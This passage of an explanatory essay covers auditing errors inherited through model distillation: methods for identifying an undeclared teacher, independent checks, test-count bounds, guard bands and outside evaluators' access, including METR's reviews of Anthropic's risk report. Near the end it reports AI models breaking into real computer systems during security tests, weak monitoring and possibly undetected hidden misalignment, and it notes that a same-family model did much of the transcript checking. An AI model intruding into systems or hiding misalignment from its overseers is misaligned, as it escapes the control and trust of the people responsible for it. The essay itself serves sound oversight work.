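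The agencies' advice to American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation also makes auditing harder. A student trained on altered replies would learn errors that the teacher does not make for ordinary customers. An auditor who tested the teacher through an ordinary account would therefore underestimate the errors passed to the student.

A supplier can also break the chain by updating a model without changing its name. Suppose a developer measures a teacher's error rate in March, the supplier updates the teacher in May, and the developer collects its replies for training in June. The March error rate is then for a version of the teacher that the student never learned from.

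Measurement institutes guard against similar drift in their standards. *Provenance in the Context of Metrological Traceability* gives the example of an institute that measures the same object with its primary standard and a separate control standard, then repeats both measurements later and charts the results. A developer could similarly give fixed prompts to the supplier's model and to an open model whose weights it keeps frozen, then repeat the test later. A change in both error rates probably means the judge has changed, while a change in only the supplier's rate probably means the supplier's model has.

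The number of prompts limits what this check can detect. If the teacher's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, 2,000 prompts should produce about 20 errors before the change and 40 after. The difference of 20 has a standard uncertainty of about 8, so the check would probably detect the change. With 200 prompts, the expected counts are 2 and 4, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Identifying an undeclared teacher

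When the record doesn't name the teacher, it may be possible to identify it from the student's writing. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on text from one of five teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher. Measures of text similarity did little better than chance. The teachers' probabilities were also unreliable, since Gemma assigned a low probability to summaries written by its own student.

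Grammar worked better. The researchers labelled each word with its part of speech, so that "the old model invents" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They found the 50 most common sequences of four labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from them. The classifier identified the correct teacher from the students' text 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. It had to choose one of the five teachers, so it could not detect when the real teacher was missing from the list.

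Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use an earlier version of the student as a baseline. For each candidate teacher, they calculate how much more probable its replies are under the student than under the earlier version. Suppose one candidate's replies have an average log-probability per token of −0.9 under the student and −1.3 under the earlier version, while another's have −0.7 and −0.8. The second candidate's replies are more probable under the student, but the first candidate's gained more (0.4 compared with 0.1), so the first is more likely to be the teacher.

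The researchers trained 24 students and tested the 19 that had improved on their original models. The method picked the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero. This is a serious limitation because many commercial models hide their reasoning.

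Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher was harder than choosing the most likely one. The method requires a threshold, and a threshold set with one group of teachers worked poorly for others. The method was right in 63 of 76 cases when the student was new but the teacher was familiar, and in 46 of 76 when the teacher was new. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates in the second test, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

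*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) again uses grammar, in a method called SCOUT that needs only text. SCOUT builds an average profile of each candidate's grammatical patterns and measures the student's distance from each profile. It then adjusts for how close the other candidates are to that profile, because a model with a very ordinary style would otherwise seem close to every model. The main test used 12 public models descended from R1. Other groups had trained most of them further without using any more of R1's replies. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1. Each type of prompt had two test sets, and a range means their results differed.

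| Method | What it needs | Maths prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Text | 9 | 1 |
| Rawat and colleagues, version before distillation | Token probabilities and the earlier version | 12 | 0–4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, version after distillation | Token probabilities and the later version | 3 | 2 |
| Jang and colleagues | Text | 12 | 12 |

SCOUT's perfect score is less conclusive than it looks because the 12 models it was tested on were far from independent. All of them had the same original teacher and descended from just two distilled models. A separate experiment used 38 newly trained students with several teachers. SCOUT detected the teacher for 33 of them, and it did not flag any other model when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates.

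Even if those 38 students were independent, seeing no false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. If one in ten suspected models had learned from a given teacher, only about 55% of the models flagged by a method with that false-alarm rate would have learned from it. SCOUT also became much worse at identifying the exact model when close relatives of the teacher were added to the list. Jang and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning can erase the evidence and that a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used a teacher.

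A watermark gives stronger evidence, but the owner has to add it before the text leaves the teacher. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark that slightly shifts a model's choice of words. A detector flagged 79% to 81% of texts from students of watermarked teachers and about 1.4% of texts from control students.

At best, all these methods can only identify the teacher model. The auditor still has to measure the teacher's errors and how many of them the student inherited. For traits that pass through unrelated data, the auditor would also need to know whether the two models started from the same weights.

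### Testing against something independent

Comparing a student with its teacher can reveal transfer error but not imported error, which both models share. To find imported error, the auditor needs human judgement or a model with a different ancestry.

National measurement institutes face the same problem, because no higher laboratory can check their primary standards. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* mentions a 1999 arrangement under which the institutes show one another that their measurements are equivalent. Typically, several institutes measure the same object and publish how far each result lies from a shared reference value. Their agreement means less if one institute's standard was calibrated against another's.

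Evaluators could hold similar comparisons with a frozen model or a fixed file of replies. A file would test only how they judge replies, whereas a model would also test their prompts and sampling settings. Every evaluator can have an exact copy of the model, whereas a travelling mass standard can pick up dust or wear on the way. But if all the evaluators use the same automatic judge, their agreement may come from the judge.

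A second model can help people find errors, but it helps less when the two models share more mistakes. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 10,000 questions wrong. A model from another family gives the same wrong answer to 60 of those questions, answers the other 40 correctly, and gets 50 other questions wrong. The two models disagree on 90 questions. Reviewers who check all 90 will find 40 of the assistant's errors but miss the other 60, which are among the 9,910 questions on which the models agree.

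If the reviewers also check 1,000 of those agreed answers at random, they should find about six errors. They can then estimate the assistant's total at about 100, with a standard uncertainty of 23. Checking 1,090 random answers without a second model would give an uncertainty of 28, so using the second model helps only modestly. If the models shared just 10 errors, checking 1,000 agreed answers and all 140 disagreements would cut the uncertainty to about 9. The smaller gain is probably more realistic, because Kim and colleagues found that even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In both cases, people have to check some of the agreed answers.

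### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, an auditor can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If failures do occur, the auditor needs more tests to reach the same conclusion:

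| Failures found | Tests needed for a limit of 0.1% | Tests needed for a limit of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The auditor should fix the number of tests in advance. Adding tests after each failure until the result looks good would give a bad model extra chances to pass. But a rule that allows no failures rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.005%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

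The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor uses 300 prompts and samples 100 replies to each, replies to the same prompt will tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 replies carry about as much information as 2,750 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Dividing 30,000 independent tests equally among ten languages loosens the bound by a similar amount, to 0.1% for each language, because each gets only 3,000 tests.

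Nobody is likely to read 30,000 replies, so an automatic judge would select which ones people check. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies, reviewers have about 150 false alarms to read, which is manageable. Missed failures are a bigger problem because no one looks at them. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the auditor needs about 33,000 tests instead of 30,000. If it misses every failure of a particular kind, no number of tests will bound how often that kind occurs.

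### Leaving a margin below the limit

An estimated rate just under the limit isn't enough to accept the model, because the estimate is uncertain. If the limit is 0.1% and the estimate is exactly 0.1%, the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Metrologists therefore set a stricter limit for acceptance and call the margin between the two limits a guard band.

A limit of 0.1% corresponds to log-odds of −6.91. With β at 0.5, the budget for the Swahili assistant gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.95, twice the standard uncertainty. Subtracting this from the limit gives −7.86, or 0.039%, so the auditor should accept a model only if its estimated rate is below about 0.04%. At that threshold, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is about 2%, compared with 14% for an estimate of 0.06%. The Swahili assistant, with a predicted rate of 0.67%, would clearly fail.

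The same margin above the limit gives 0.26%, and a model with a higher estimate is very probably too unsafe. If the estimate is between 0.04% and 0.26%, more evidence is needed. A guard band also keeps some acceptable models from passing. A model with a true rate of 0.03% would get an estimate above the 0.04% acceptance limit about three times in ten. Halving the expanded uncertainty to roughly 0.5 would raise the acceptance limit to 0.06%, so better measurement can help a developer as much as a safer model would.

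Direct testing is one way to reduce the uncertainty. If an auditor counts k failures, the logarithm of the failure rate has a standard uncertainty of about 1/√k. Reducing this to 0.2 takes 25 failures, or about 62,500 tests at a failure rate of 0.04%. The auditor still has to add any uncertainty about the judge.

### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders can test a released model, but they depend on its developer for the record of how it was trained. Their access increased considerably in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) within about two weeks and had much more information for the second.

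Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

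For the second review, on automated research, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would get access similar to employees' and that the company could not veto their reports.

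Other companies have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These assessments concern the risks posed by finished models and the agents built on them, which is a different task from tracing errors back to an anchor.

Preparing information for outsiders can expose gaps in a company's records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR then found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Claude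 reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, so a model from the same family as those under investigation did much of the checking. People or an unrelated model would need to recheck a sample to find any blind spots that the models share.

The risk report has a similar weakness. One of its arguments is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. That experience is reasonable evidence only if evaluators would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models. Otherwise, the newer models could have inherited it despite the earlier models' good record.

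To audit an anchor, an evaluator would need to run the frozen anchor and the released model on the same prompts, see the training settings, and publish the results. Access to one company may not be enough if the teacher belongs to another, because the student's developer cannot hand over the teacher's weights and the owner can withdraw the teacher at any time. Developers should therefore measure a teacher's errors while they still have access to it, and keep a large sample of its replies for auditors to judge later.
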